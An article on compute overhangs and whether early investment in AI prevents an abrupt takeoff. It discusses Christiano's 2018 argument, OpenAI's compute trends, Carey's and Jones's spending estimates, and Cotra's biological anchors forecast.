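# Investment responsiveness as an argument against late compute overhangs

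## Compute overhangs and the claim that investment prevents them

A compute overhang is computing power, or money to buy it, that could be used for artificial intelligence but has not been yet. The idea comes up mostly in forecasts of how suddenly transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. If a large overhang still exists when such AI first becomes possible, whoever builds it could multiply the resources behind it in weeks or months, leaving everyone else little time to react.

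Some people who expect AI to arrive more gradually think investors will prevent a compute overhang. They expect AI to make money well before it transforms the economy, which will lead investors to fund developers heavily and developers to spend the money on computing power. By the time the decisive systems appear, so much of the available money will already be in use that nobody will be able to raise spending a thousandfold. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for this view in a 2018 essay. The argument applies only to spending, so it doesn't limit what a developer could gain from better algorithms.

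### Hardware, money and algorithms

The early uses of "overhang" concerned late software. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, took up a forecast by several prominent AI researchers that processors more powerful than a human brain will soon be cheap, and that human-level software will follow within about two decades. They asked what would happen if the software took much longer, and Sandberg (2010) summarized their answer in *Why early singularities are softer*. If the software comes early, the first human-level AI will run on something like the largest computer its makers can afford. They will have no spare machines for further copies, so growth will have to wait for more hardware. If the software comes late, after decades of ever cheaper chips, its makers will have a "hardware overhang" and can immediately run many copies, or faster and bigger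 versions. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a singularity (runaway growth in machine intelligence) that is both late and smooth.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon used the term "computing overhang" in much the same sense in 2012, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a wide readership. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he suggested that when human-level software arrives, there may already be enough computing power to run a huge number of fast copies of it. *Hardware overhang*, a reference page by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, also includes the opposite case in its definition, in which the software arrives while the hardware for it is still expensive, so the first powerful system stays rare.

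The hardware in a compute overhang may already be in use for other work. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an invented example of how an AI company might report its use of computing power: 64 percent on research into more capable models, 19 percent on serving customers, 7 percent idle, and the rest on safeguards and other research. Switching the idle and customer-serving machines to research into more capable models would increase the compute for that research by a factor of only about 1.4. A very large hardware overhang at such a company would have to come from machines it does not yet control.

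Getting those machines takes money, and the investment argument mostly concerns "overhang" in the sense of unspent money. Bostrom reasoned that over short periods, computing power grows roughly in line with funding, and that cloud services let a project expand without waiting for hardware to be delivered. How far a project can grow depends on its starting size. A program that runs on a PC could expand by a factor of thousands for about a million dollars, whereas one that already fills a supercomputer would cost far more to expand. In *Taboo “compute overhang”*, Stein-Perlman (2023) complained that researchers were using several incompatible definitions, and suggested that the best candidate was how much developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. (A training run is the computation that produces one AI model.) AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a post from the same year, measures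 this in orders of magnitude of training compute.

A third use of "overhang" concerns efficiency. The LessWrong forum's wiki entry *Computing Overhang* describes a situation where new algorithms get far more out of existing computers than the old ones did. A reader of Stein-Perlman's post pointed out that this could happen before or after artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as a person across most intellectual work). Before AGI, an insight might make it achievable on budgets well below the maximum. After AGI, the first such system might help find designs that get much more intelligence from the same machines. Bostrom also mentioned "algorithm overhang", though he thought it perhaps less likely than the other kinds.

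### Why a late overhang would make takeoff abrupt

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from modest effects to overwhelming ones. Normally, a developer can grow only as fast as it can raise money and chipmakers can supply it. If the budget of the largest AI project doubles every year, a thousandfold increase takes about ten years, and governments, competitors and safety researchers can watch it happen. In a late overhang, one that still exists when transformative AI first becomes possible, the money and rentable machines are already available, so the same growth could happen in a few months.

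Bostrom modeled the rate of improvement in a machine's intelligence as the effort going into it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Spare hardware lowers the difficulty, and he expected a visible success to speed up improvement further by drawing in effort. He thought the increase in effort could be especially dramatic if human-level AI took the world by surprise, since a small research project might then suddenly become the focus of intense work around the world.

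Bostrom and Christiano define "fast" and "slow" takeoff differently. Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, which is minutes to days in a fast takeoff and decades or centuries in a slow one. Christiano, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, uses economic growth instead. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Otherwise the takeoff is fast, and the largest effects arrive without large economic effects some years earlier. Even a slow takeoff in this sense is hectic, since output must grow about 19 percent a year to double in four years.

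A small difference in how fast AI output grows can also decide whether a takeoff counts as slow or fast. A commenter on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently Christiano himself, worked through a simple case in which AI output adds to human output and triples every year. Total output first doubles within one year when AI output goes from 100 to 300 percent of human output. AI output was close to zero four years before that year began, so total output had about doubled over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output brings the increase just past doubling. Tripling therefore barely counts as slow takeoff, and anything much faster counts as fast. The commenter had previously given fast takeoff on this definition a 30 percent chance and raised that to 40 to 50 percent.

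### The argument in three steps

The germ of the investment argument appeared as a complaint about Bostrom's book. In *Superintelligence 6*, the thread of an online reading group, one participant granted that a human-level AI running on very little hardware could expand cheaply, but found it surprising that its makers would not have expanded it already, if hardware was so cheap and so helpful. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* puts the same objection in terms of money: a hardware overhang requires AI researchers who are content to leave money on the table. The investment argument extends this from researchers to everyone with capital. It has two premises and a conclusion:

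1. The value premise: AI becomes visibly valuable before it becomes transformative.
2. The capital premise: investors respond to that value early and on a large scale.
3. The spending conclusion: spending therefore cannot rise a thousandfold at the end.

The value premise requires that a system partway to transformative AI be worth something, that investors be able to see this, and that some years pass between the first obvious profits and the transformation. Bostrom described a case in which this fails. An AI has one component full of specialized tricks and another capable of general reasoning, and the general component contributes nothing as long as the tricks give better answers. It can improve for years without any visible effect. Once it passes the specialized component, the performance of the whole system suddenly starts to climb. Investors watching such a system would have had no reason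 to invest until very late. The reading group raised a similar possibility, that systems below human level might be unable to use the extra resources at all. The participant who raised it recognized that anyone who defends an abrupt takeoff this way has to explain the jump in ability and can no longer attribute it to the spare resources.

The capital premise requires that AI progress attract more spending and that the spending produce useful computing power. AI Impacts lists revenue and the promise of greater capabilities among the things that lead to further spending on AI. On whether that money becomes useful compute, *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes. In one, developers can convert large sums efficiently into training compute, and capability depends on that compute alone. In the other, extra spending on a training run much larger than any previous one yields almost no benefit.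 AI Impacts places the truth somewhere in between but doesn't claim to know where. If chips and data centers take years to build, early investment closes the gap slowly, but a developer who tries to scale up suddenly at the last moment faces the same delays.

Investors also have to keep investing, which nobody can take for granted after the stock market crash of November 2026. According to MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, doubts about AI revenue had already driven AI stocks down sharply that year. And investors have to back something close to the right technology. If transformative AI comes from a neglected approach, the billions already spent on a rival approach will not have raised the neglected project's budget, but they will have created a large supply of chips that it could rent.

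### Spending headroom

How large a jump remains possible at a given moment is a matter of simple division:

spending headroom = highest possible spending on a project ÷ current spending on it

Suppose a project costs $10 million, but the world could spend $10 billion on it if enough people believed in it. Its headroom is the ratio of the two, or 1,000. If investors notice that the work is valuable and raise the budget to $1 billion, while the ceiling stays the same, headroom falls to 10. If spending doubles every year, it would take about ten years to reach the ceiling from the first budget and a little over three from the second.

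The spending conclusion is about the second situation. It allows a large overhang early on and a tenfold jump at the end, which would still be significant. It also depends on the ceiling, which the example held fixed. The success that persuades investors to spend $1 billion may persuade governments and larger companies that $100 billion would be reasonable, and headroom would then be 100. For headroom to shrink, current spending has to rise faster than the ceiling, which is the most that anyone would be willing and able to spend. If investment continues, this must eventually happen because the world's output limits the ceiling, but whether it happens before transformative AI is an empirical question.

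Spending will usually have room to grow by a larger factor than computing power. Bostrom noted that hardware prices may rise as digital minds use a growing share of the world's installed computing capacity, in which case ten times the money would buy less than ten times the hardware.

None of this applies if a government holds spending down. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger (2023) described the usual worry, in which a worldwide ban stops all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then ends completely. Hardware keeps improving during the ban, so developers could afterwards train systems with far more compute than before. Heninger looked for precedents in other technologies and found none. The mechanism is still a concern in work on AI treaties. In the model in Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, installed compute doubles every six months whether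 or not a lab is pausing, so a lab that pauses has more compute when it reaches each later level of capability. A rival six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months once the pause has lasted two years. The six-month doubling time is an assumption. If it held for Heninger's five years, compute would grow about a thousandfold, but research in Gan's model would speed up only about 32-fold, because quadrupling compute doubles the pace.

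AI Impacts doubts that a paused lab could catch up completely, because people are better at a very large training run if they did a somewhat smaller one the year before. Either way, competition among investors cannot eliminate an overhang when the law forbids them to use the extra compute.

### Effective compute

The larger gap in the argument is algorithmic. What a developer gets from its machines depends on how well its methods use them, and forecasters combine the two in one quantity:

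effective compute = computing power × efficiency of the algorithms

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a precise measure of the second factor, the compute-equivalent gain. If an old training method needs compute C to reach some level of performance and a new method needs only C/f, the gain is f. With a gain of 100, a $10 million run does what used to cost $1 billion.

If researchers at the invented project with $1 billion in spending and a headroom of 10 find a hundredfold gain in efficiency, and its backers then spend up to the ceiling, effective compute rises a thousandfold. The takeoff may then be abrupt even though the conclusion about spending is still true. The two factors are also not fully independent, because the efficiency gain f can depend on C. An improvement that looks modest in small runs can be worth much more in large ones, so part of what a spending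 increase buys may be efficiency.

A participant in the *Superintelligence 6* thread guessed that buying or renting more hardware might give the makers of a new AI a factor of 1,000, and optimizing the software another 1,000, for a millionfold increase within two years. The investment argument applies directly to the hardware factor. Another participant extended it to software, asking why the developers would not have done most of that optimizing before they reached human level. The reply was that programmers typically get something working first and make it fast afterwards. This rests on one person's experience with databases and matrix calculations, and that person offered no guarantees. Still, it points to a real difference between hardware and software, since anyone with enough money can buy chips but not an algorithm that nobody has thought of. Investors can fund the search for better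 algorithms, which should find the easier gains early, but they cannot determine when a discovery will happen.

AI itself may also do the searching. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that once AI systems automate AI research, each improvement could help produce the next quickly enough to overcome diminishing returns. Such progress could accelerate on a fixed budget.

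Early investment may even enlarge the overhang that Shulman and Sandberg first had in mind. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, devrandom (2024) estimated that if something like today's language models reaches AGI, the hardware that trained it could run a million or more copies of it at once. Training takes much more compute than running a single copy, so the more money investors put into training before AGI, the more copies the developer can run once it arrives.

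## 2018: Christiano's case that a cheaper system would have been built earlier

Christiano published *Takeoff speeds* on his blog, The Sideways View, on February 24, 2018. His argument starts from engineering rather than capital markets. A slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build, so he expects somebody to build a slightly worse AGI before anybody builds AGI. He adds that the worse version would also radically transform the world, producing growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as AGI would.

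In a short companion post, Christiano wrote that this reasoning has a great historical track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. If it holds for AI, economic growth has to pass through intermediate rates such as 30 percent a year, rather than jump from 3 percent to 3,000 percent as in the fast takeoff he argues against. He expects weaker AI to have thrown the world into turmoil before superintelligent AI arrives.

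### What the essay states

Most of the essay replies to arguments for fast takeoff, and two of these replies contain the investment argument. Christiano named each reply after the argument it answers. "AGI will be a side-effect" answers the argument that nobody will be trying to build AGI and that researchers will create it while working on something else, in which case investors could hardly fund it in advance. Christiano replies that he expects people to see AGI coming and to invest heavily. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects an abrupt takeoff, also predicted a deliberate AGI project, though he rejected most of the rest of the essay.

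In "Train vs. test", Christiano responds to the idea that scaling up a model could itself cause a jump, if one developer trains a system far larger than any before it. He thinks someone else would have trained a slightly worse one first. If a developer can raise $X to train an AGI that could take over the world, he argues, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise $X/2 to train an AGI that could "merely radically transform the world", because its owner would collect six months of "absurd profits".

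Christiano therefore states a very strong form of the value premise, that the system just short of the decisive one is already transforming the world. He also states the capital premise, but less fully, since he expects heavy investment without saying how early it will come. The argument in the $X/2 passage requires investors to be only six months ahead.

Christiano uses the $X/2 passage to show that a weaker AGI precedes a stronger one. He doesn't conclude in either reply that there is a limit on how fast budgets can grow. Later readers took that step, and the thousandfold figure entered the debate with the language model GPT-3 in 2020. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky spelled out the step on Christiano's behalf, using the game of Go as an example. In Yudkowsky's version, if computers improved so sharply at Go because the AI company DeepMind suddenly spent far more on research than anyone had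 before, Christiano would say that AGI cannot jump in the same way, because competitors will already be spending all they can afford by then.

Christiano largely accepted this, but divided it into two predictions: that things are easier to improve when people have spent little on them, and that people will spend a great deal on every technology relevant to AGI. He guessed that they were spending perhaps $1 billion a year at the time, and imagined this rising until it was limited by the supply of skilled labor rather than money. The conclusion about spending depends on the second prediction. If that prediction is wrong, AGI could resemble Go, where one well-funded team overtook a field that had received little investment.

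### Applying the halving repeatedly

The $X/2 passage looks back only one step. But whoever spent $X/2 was in much the same position as whoever spent $X. If that project made money, someone could presumably have made money with half as much another six months before. Repeating the step n times gives a minimum for what the largest project should have cost at each earlier date:

spending n half-years before the final project ≥ X ÷ 2ⁿ

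Ten halvings take five years and divide the budget by 1,024. If the final project costs $10 billion, the minimum runs as follows:

| Time before the final project | Least that the largest project should cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion |
| 6 months | $5 billion |
| 1 year | $2.5 billion |
| 2 years | $625 million |
| 3 years | $156 million |
| 4 years | $39 million |
| 5 years | $9.8 million |

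The table, read from the bottom up, shows the steepest rise in spending toward $X that the rule allows. Spending doubles every six months, so a thousandfold rise takes five years. A slower rise from a higher starting point also satisfies the rule.

Even so, the budget of the largest project could rise 256-fold over the four years in Christiano's definition of slow takeoff. If developers follow the steepest schedule and start one project every six months, the last project costs about as much as all the earlier ones combined.

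The result also depends on two round numbers, six months and one half. If a project with half the budget is worth funding three months earlier instead of six, a thousandfold rise in spending takes two and a half years. If the project six months earlier costs a tenth as much instead of half, the rise takes 18 months.

The argument also gets weaker when the step is repeated for earlier systems. Christiano could call the last halving almost certain to pay off because a system just short of world domination would be fabulously useful. The $10 million system of five years earlier has to earn back only $10 million, but it is also far weaker, and the passage doesn't show that it would have any customers. Every step matters, because if investors ignore AI for the first four of the five years and the largest budget stays near $10 million, the entire thousandfold rise has to happen in the last year.

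### When the earlier project pays

Each halving assumes that the earlier project earns back its cost before a better system replaces it. Christiano's reasoning implies a simple condition:

p × s × V × L > C

C is the cost of the earlier project and p is the chance it works. V is the value its system produces each month, s is the share of that value its owner keeps as profit, and L is the number of months before its customers switch to a better system. The left side is the project's expected earnings. The condition ignores interest and assumes a failed project earns nothing.

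The $5 billion project in the table has a lead of six months and an even chance of success. If its system would produce $10 billion of value a month and the owner would keep a fifth of that, the expected earnings are 0.5 × 0.2 × $10 billion × 6, or $6 billion, so the project is worth funding. The margin is only $1 billion, though, and a drop in any of the four factors can eliminate it.

A capability threshold reduces V. If a system built for half the money lacks an essential ability and produces $1 billion a month instead of $10 billion, expected earnings fall to $600 million and a sensible investor waits. Nuclear weapons have such a threshold, because below a critical mass the chain reaction dies out rather than producing a proportionally smaller explosion.

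Christiano thought the best argument for a threshold in AI was the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. If a slightly worse AGI compared to the real one as a chimpanzee does to a human, it would be of little use. His answer is that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful. If general ability helps a lot, they will build it in as early as they can, even if that makes the system slower or more expensive.

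That is a good reason to expect developers to look for a cheap, weak form of general ability, but it doesn't show that one exists. Christiano thinks one does, because he doubts that AGI depends on a single "secret sauce" and thinks past AI applications owed relatively little to key insights. If he is wrong about this, and nobody has had the crucial insight six months earlier, the $X/2 project is impossible at any price.

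A short lead reduces L. With a three-month lead instead of six, the same project brings in $3 billion, less than it cost. The months before customers adopt the system don't count, so if adoption takes two months, a six-month lead brings in $4 billion from four months of sales. Christiano expects adoption to get faster as systems improve, with AI of intermediate power taking an intermediate time to deploy.

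But leads may shrink for the same reason. In the debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano described AI systems that double the speed of AI research, then perhaps double it again after six months, and again after three. If each system is overtaken in half the time the last one was, its monthly profits must double for it to earn as much in total. They may well double, since the systems are also getting better, but the condition still becomes harder to meet in the final stretch, which is the period the argument is about.

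Competition reduces s. If several developers train similar systems at once, they undercut each other and most of the value goes to their customers. With a tenth of the value instead of a fifth, the owner in the example earns $3 billion on a $5 billion project, although the system still produces $10 billion of value a month. The value premise is then true but the capital premise fails, because investors have good reason to hold back even though everyone can see that AI is valuable.

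Christiano's second version of the argument doesn't depend on sales. If the final AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to dominate everyone else, then someone could have spent less earlier on a weaker system that gave them a large military advantage, and used that advantage to seize the later project. A government seeking military advantage wouldn't care what share of the system's value it could keep as profit, but the weaker system would have to work as a weapon, and the government would have to be willing to use it.

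Finally, investors act on their own estimate of p. If they put the chance of success at 5 percent when it is really 50 percent, they will expect earnings of $600 million rather than $6 billion and turn down a project worth funding. Christiano's argument depends most here on his claim that people will see AGI coming.

### Spending on training runs in 2018

Data on the growth of training runs appeared within three months of the essay. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), posted on May 16, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. This was an increase of more than 300,000-fold, whereas doubling every two years would have produced a sevenfold increase. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) reported the finding a day later, using the doubling time of 3.5 months that OpenAI had first given, and noted that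 AI Impacts had not verified the calculations. OpenAI aimed to estimate the compute for each run to within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough for a trend this steep.

The finding comes from OpenAI's chart *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, named after two of the systems on it. AlexNet, an image recognition program, trained for five to six days on two graphics cards. AlphaGo Zero was DeepMind's Go program. Better chips account for part of the growth in training compute between them, but OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

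More spending could not have produced all of this growth earlier. According to OpenAI, large training runs between 2014 and 2016 used 10 to 100 chips, and adding more brought diminishing returns. In 2016 and 2017, new training methods and faster connections between chips greatly increased the number that a run could use effectively. An investor who offered a hundred times the usual budget in 2015 would probably have got much less than a hundred times the useful compute. Part of the gap between what developers spent and what the world could afford was therefore not yet a usable overhang.

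In a later addendum, OpenAI extended the series back to 1959 and found a doubling time of about two years until 2012. The booms and busts in AI funding over that period hardly show up in the trend. This counts against the capital premise, because it suggests that enthusiasm for AI had little effect on how much compute researchers put into a model for half a century. OpenAI tentatively attributes the trend to both limits on how much compute those systems could use and how much people were willing to spend on larger experiments. If the technical limits were the main cause, investors can close an overhang only when developers have methods that benefit from more compute.

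By 2018 they had such methods, and the sums were still small. OpenAI believed that the hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy and the amortized cost, the part of the price attributable to one run, was much lower. C is therefore smaller than the purchase price for a company that can reuse its chips. Most neural network compute went to running finished models, so companies could also move existing machines to training. OpenAI put the world's total hardware budget at $1 trillion a year and concluded that the absolute limits were far away.

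### How long the growth could last

AI Impacts published a reply on July 10 that turned the compute trend into a spending trend. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, started from a tenfold rise in compute about every year. The price of a unit of compute was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, which covered only a small part of the increase. He concluded that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (His footnote inverts one of the rates. The correct range is about 1.05 to 1.3 years, which changes little.)

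Spending that grows this fast doubles every four to five months, compared with every six in Christiano's example, and rises a thousandfold in three to four years instead of five. On the trend line, the largest run of six months earlier cost roughly 35 to 45 percent as much as the current one, compared with half in his example. His figures were only illustrative, but developers were scaling up in steps of about the size he described. The trend doesn't show that each step paid for itself, because many of the systems on the chart were research projects, and some, such as Go-playing programs, had few obvious customers.

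Carey then estimated how much further spending could rise. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero, including preliminary experiments, at roughly $10 million. For private companies he set a ceiling of $20 billion, about what Amazon and Google each spent on research and development in a year. For the US government he used $200 billion, or 1 percent of US output. The Manhattan Project had taken about that share of output, and NASA had taken about half that share at the height of the Apollo program.

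| | Ceiling | Spending headroom in 2018 | Time until the trend reaches the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company | $20 billion | 2,000 | about 3.5 to 4.5 years |
| US government | $200 billion | 20,000 | 5 to 6 years |

Carey's estimates imply that even a private company could have afforded a thousandfold increase in spending in 2018. This is consistent with the conclusion about spending, provided the gap between actual and affordable spending closes before AI becomes transformative. Carey calculated how quickly the gap would close if the trend continued. He treated his figures as upper bounds, since the trend could stop sooner if AI research turned out to be less useful than people hoped.

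Special-purpose chips that made compute another thousand times cheaper would extend the trend by three to four years, to a total of at most about ten. After that, the economy would have to grow tenfold or more each year for the trend to continue. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had told a House committee that he expected five more years of the trend on proven hardware. Carey thought this was bold, because private companies would no longer be able to keep up by then.

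Whether the gap closes in time depends on how much compute transformative AI requires, and Carey compared the trend with several guesses at that amount. One is the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years, which might be enough for an AI that learns as efficiently as a person. The median estimate is about 7 million petaflop/s-days. (A petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day.) AlphaGo Zero used 1,860, so the trend would reach the median in about three and a half years. By then the largest experiment would cost between about $3 billion and $18 billion, and a private company's headroom would be below seven.

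The lowest estimate is about 200 petaflop/s-days, which AlphaGo Zero had already exceeded. If that estimate is right, developers in 2018 had enough compute and lacked only the algorithm. Someone who found the algorithm that year could have raised spending on it by a factor of 2,000. The same spending trend is therefore compatible with a large late overhang or almost none, depending on which estimate about the brain is right, and those estimates span more than eleven orders of magnitude.

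AI Impacts also published a more pessimistic reading of OpenAI's data, Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*. Garfinkel pointed out that if compute had been growing faster than people realized, they had overestimated both what each increase achieved and how long the increases could continue. In other fields, such as drug development, he noted, people usually take rapidly rising research costs as a bad sign for future progress. He expected that, without major changes, AI progress would slow fairly soon, at a level people would find disappointing. He also cautioned that OpenAI's data covers only the best-funded projects, which are a poor guide to future progress if it depends on the compute an ordinary talented researcher can get.

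Low returns on compute would help Christiano's argument in one way. If doubling the budget improves a system only a little, a system built six months earlier at half the price is nearly as good, and its owner can charge nearly as much for it. But low returns also give investors less reason to pay for the next doubling. If Garfinkel is right about the slowdown, developers may reach the limit of what anyone will spend while AI is still far from transformative. That would leave no room for a thousandfold increase at the end, but only because spending had already reached its limit.

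## 2020: GPT-3 and the claim that a thousandfold increase was affordable

The steep growth that OpenAI charted in 2018 did not last. In May 2020, OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model (a program trained to predict text). Training it used about 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, only twice as much as AlphaGo Zero had used two and a half years earlier. At the pace shown in OpenAI's chart, the compute used in the largest training run would have grown more than 400-fold in that time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, later wrote that the trend may already have been breaking when OpenAI published the chart.

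Spending had therefore stopped catching up with what companies could afford, just as researchers found a method that seemed to make more spending worthwhile. GPT-3 was more than ten times the size of any earlier neural network. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen observed that GPT-3 kept improving with size, although many people had expected diminishing returns, and that its scale was still trivial by global standards.

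In July 2020, Andy Jones argued in the LessWrong post *Are we in an AI overhang?* that companies could train a model far larger than GPT-3 almost immediately. He used "overhang" for a situation in which people have been able to build transformative AI for quite some time but haven't, because nobody realized it was possible. He expected that within months GPT-3 would trigger projects a hundred times larger at companies like Google and Facebook.

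### How Jones reached a thousand

Jones put the computing cost of GPT-3 at $5 million and guessed that labor had cost another $10 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital expenditure, which he rounded to a combined $100 billion a year. A $1 billion training project looked plausible compared with that total. The self-driving car company Waymo was already raising $2 billion at a time for a technology that was further from market.

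Raising spending from $5 million to $1 billion is a 200-fold increase. The rest of the thousandfold increase would come from cheaper computing. Jones calculated that GPT-3's chips cost about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day if their price was spread over a year, whereas the cheapest suitable hardware would cost $25. He suspected that other bottlenecks made the lower price unreachable, since otherwise someone would have built GPT-3 much sooner, so he assumed that the cost would fall by a little over tenfold. He concluded that existing technology budgets could support models 100 to 1,000 times larger in the very near term.

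He described the largest model loosely. He gave it a million petaflop/s-days for $1 billion, but that is only about 275 times what GPT-3 used. A true thousandfold increase would take 3.6 million petaflop/s-days, which would cost $1 billion at about $275 per petaflop/s-day, a price between his two estimates. If computing had not become any cheaper, the thousandfold model would have cost roughly $5 billion. That is a twentieth of the three companies' combined budgets, so a thousandfold increase in spending was affordable too.

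Getting enough chips would have been harder. Jones estimated that GPT-3 needed about 500 chips for a year, or 1 percent of what the chipmaker Nvidia sold to data centers each quarter. A run a hundred times larger would have taken a full quarter's sales, and a run a thousand times larger would have taken ten quarters' sales unless it used cheaper chips. Jones acknowledged that several companies scaling up a hundredfold could exhaust the supply, and that manufacturers would struggle to expand it within months. So the overhang in 2020 was mostly money, and a company could not have spent all of it on a training run at short notice.

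He thought that after the first thousandfold increase, investment might grow another thousandfold, to $1 trillion per model, if the resulting model was clearly better than people at a wide range of work. He doubted that markets could manage this without governments. If the model could design better algorithms and hardware, he expected Christiano's slow takeoff. If it could do neither, he hoped progress would fall back to the slower pace of earlier decades.

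### A valuable method without investors

Jones wrote that GPT-3 had "obvious, immediate, transformative economic value", using "transformative" more loosely than the definition based on the industrial revolution. If he was right, 2020 is the hardest case for the capital premise, because OpenAI had published the method and the largest technology companies could easily afford to scale it up, but had not. Anyone who expects investors to notice a system just short of transformative AI would then have to explain why they overlooked GPT-3.

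One explanation is that GPT-3's value wasn't obvious to the people with money. A commenter on the post could not see what Google would use it for, given that it probably cost much more to run than Gmail's text suggestions, and wasn't sure the market was large enough to be worth Google's time. Branwen replied that better representations of web pages and advertisements would be worth billions to Google. But this was an argument about future earnings, and GPT-3 had no large revenue to show investors in July 2020.

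Another commenter asked whether there was at least a 30 percent chance that Google was right to hold back. Jones agreed that there was, but thought the remaining 70 percent justified a billion-dollar bet on being first to a trillion-dollar technology. On those figures, a company that kept only 1 percent of the value would expect to earn $7 billion. That result depends on the 70 percent, which was a number used for the sake of argument. A company that put the chance of success at 5 percent would have expected to lose money.

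Branwen thought this difference in belief was the reason. In his account, Google Brain, one of Google's AI labs, was too focused on practical products to gamble on scale. DeepMind, which Google also owned, expected to reach AGI by reproducing the human brain one module at a time. OpenAI had less money than either and bet, as a startup might, that simple methods would keep improving as they grew. The sums were small by the standards of big science, but he thought competitors lacked the conviction to spend them. Another participant compared them to carmakers, who could have concluded at any time in the previous 15 years that the future was electric but were still slow to switch.

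If Branwen was right, the capital premise was false for a time, because the companies best placed to invest misjudged what the investment would achieve. Other commenters suspected that these companies had good technical reasons to wait. Perhaps engineers must train a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) before they can learn how to train one with a trillion. OpenAI's analysis also suggested that the regular gains from scale would break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times what GPT-3 had used. Jones had mentioned this limit but thought it might apply only to models that read short passages of text.

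A commenter on *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, a later post by the researcher Rose Hadshar, pointed out that Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and that roughly half of it was computing power. That half would have paid for about a hundred runs the size of GPT-3. OpenAI had other uses for the computing power, but a shortage of money alone cannot explain why no run a hundred times larger followed in 2020.

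Nine months after the post, a reader pointed out that nobody had announced a project using close to a hundred times GPT-3's compute. Jones agreed that events had "substantially undershot" his fears and called his own post "shrill". He thought there was still a substantial chance of a tenfold larger model within 18 months, but that a hundredfold increase in that time was very unlikely. He still believed in the overhang, and said that persuading the people with the budgets was much harder than he had thought. Branwen reported after two years that both Google labs had moved enormously toward scaling.

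### Cotra's spending forecast

In the same month as Jones's post, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, finished a draft of *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, which assumed investors would respond, but over decades (Cotra, 2020). She used several comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate how much computation training a transformative model would take. She then estimated when a developer could afford it, given cheaper hardware, better algorithms and a growing willingness to spend. The report grew out of discussions with her technical advisers, Christiano and Dario Amodei, so its agreement with Christiano on investment is not independent support for his view.

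She expected spending on the largest run to rise quickly at first, to $20 million by the end of 2020, $80 million by the end of 2021 and $1 billion in 2025. It would then double every two years until 2040 and grow more slowly after that, until it reached 1 percent of the GDP of the largest national economy. From then on it would grow with that economy, at about 3 percent a year.

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* explains how Cotra arrived at these numbers. For the two-year doubling time, Cotra started from the $1 billion run and assumed that the prospect of building a transformative model would by then motivate companies' spending. She estimated how much they would be willing to spend on a whole project, and what share would go to computing for the final training run. For the ceiling, she used the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program as precedents. Hadshar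 later objected that these precedents suggest an upper bound rather than a best guess, since governments may not get involved and a company could spend 1 percent of national output only if wealth were very concentrated.

Cotra also gave a reason to expect returns for investors along the way. She distinguished tasks by how long it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. For a customer service call, this takes minutes at most, and she thought models trained on such short tasks could automate more than 5 percent of the economically valuable work people do, or make it much more efficient. Code completion was already a little useful in 2020. A transformative model might have to learn skills whose results only show after years, which would take far more computation. If so, developers could sell models trained on short tasks long before they could train a transformative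 one.

Her forecast implies that spending headroom declines steadily. In the table, 1 percent of US output is $200 billion in 2018, which is Carey's figure, and grows by 3 percent a year.

| Year | Largest training run | Ceiling | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | $250 billion | 250 |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | $285 billion | 50 |
| 2035 | $32 billion | $330 billion | 10 |
| 2040 | $181 billion | $380 billion | 2 |

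Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2050, by which time there would be almost no room left to increase spending. If it arrived in 2030 instead, a government could still increase spending fiftyfold then. The size of the late overhang in her model therefore depends as much on when transformative AI arrives as on the investors.

Two years later, a group of forecasters with strong track records expected much less investment. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022, and Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. Their forecasts for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending would double only every 8.4years, so the largest run in 2050 would cost about $300 million. Cotra's ceiling on spending is around 1,700 times that amount. If the forecasters had been right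 and transformative AI had still arrived in 2050, the overhang would have been larger than the one Jones described.

### What developers spent

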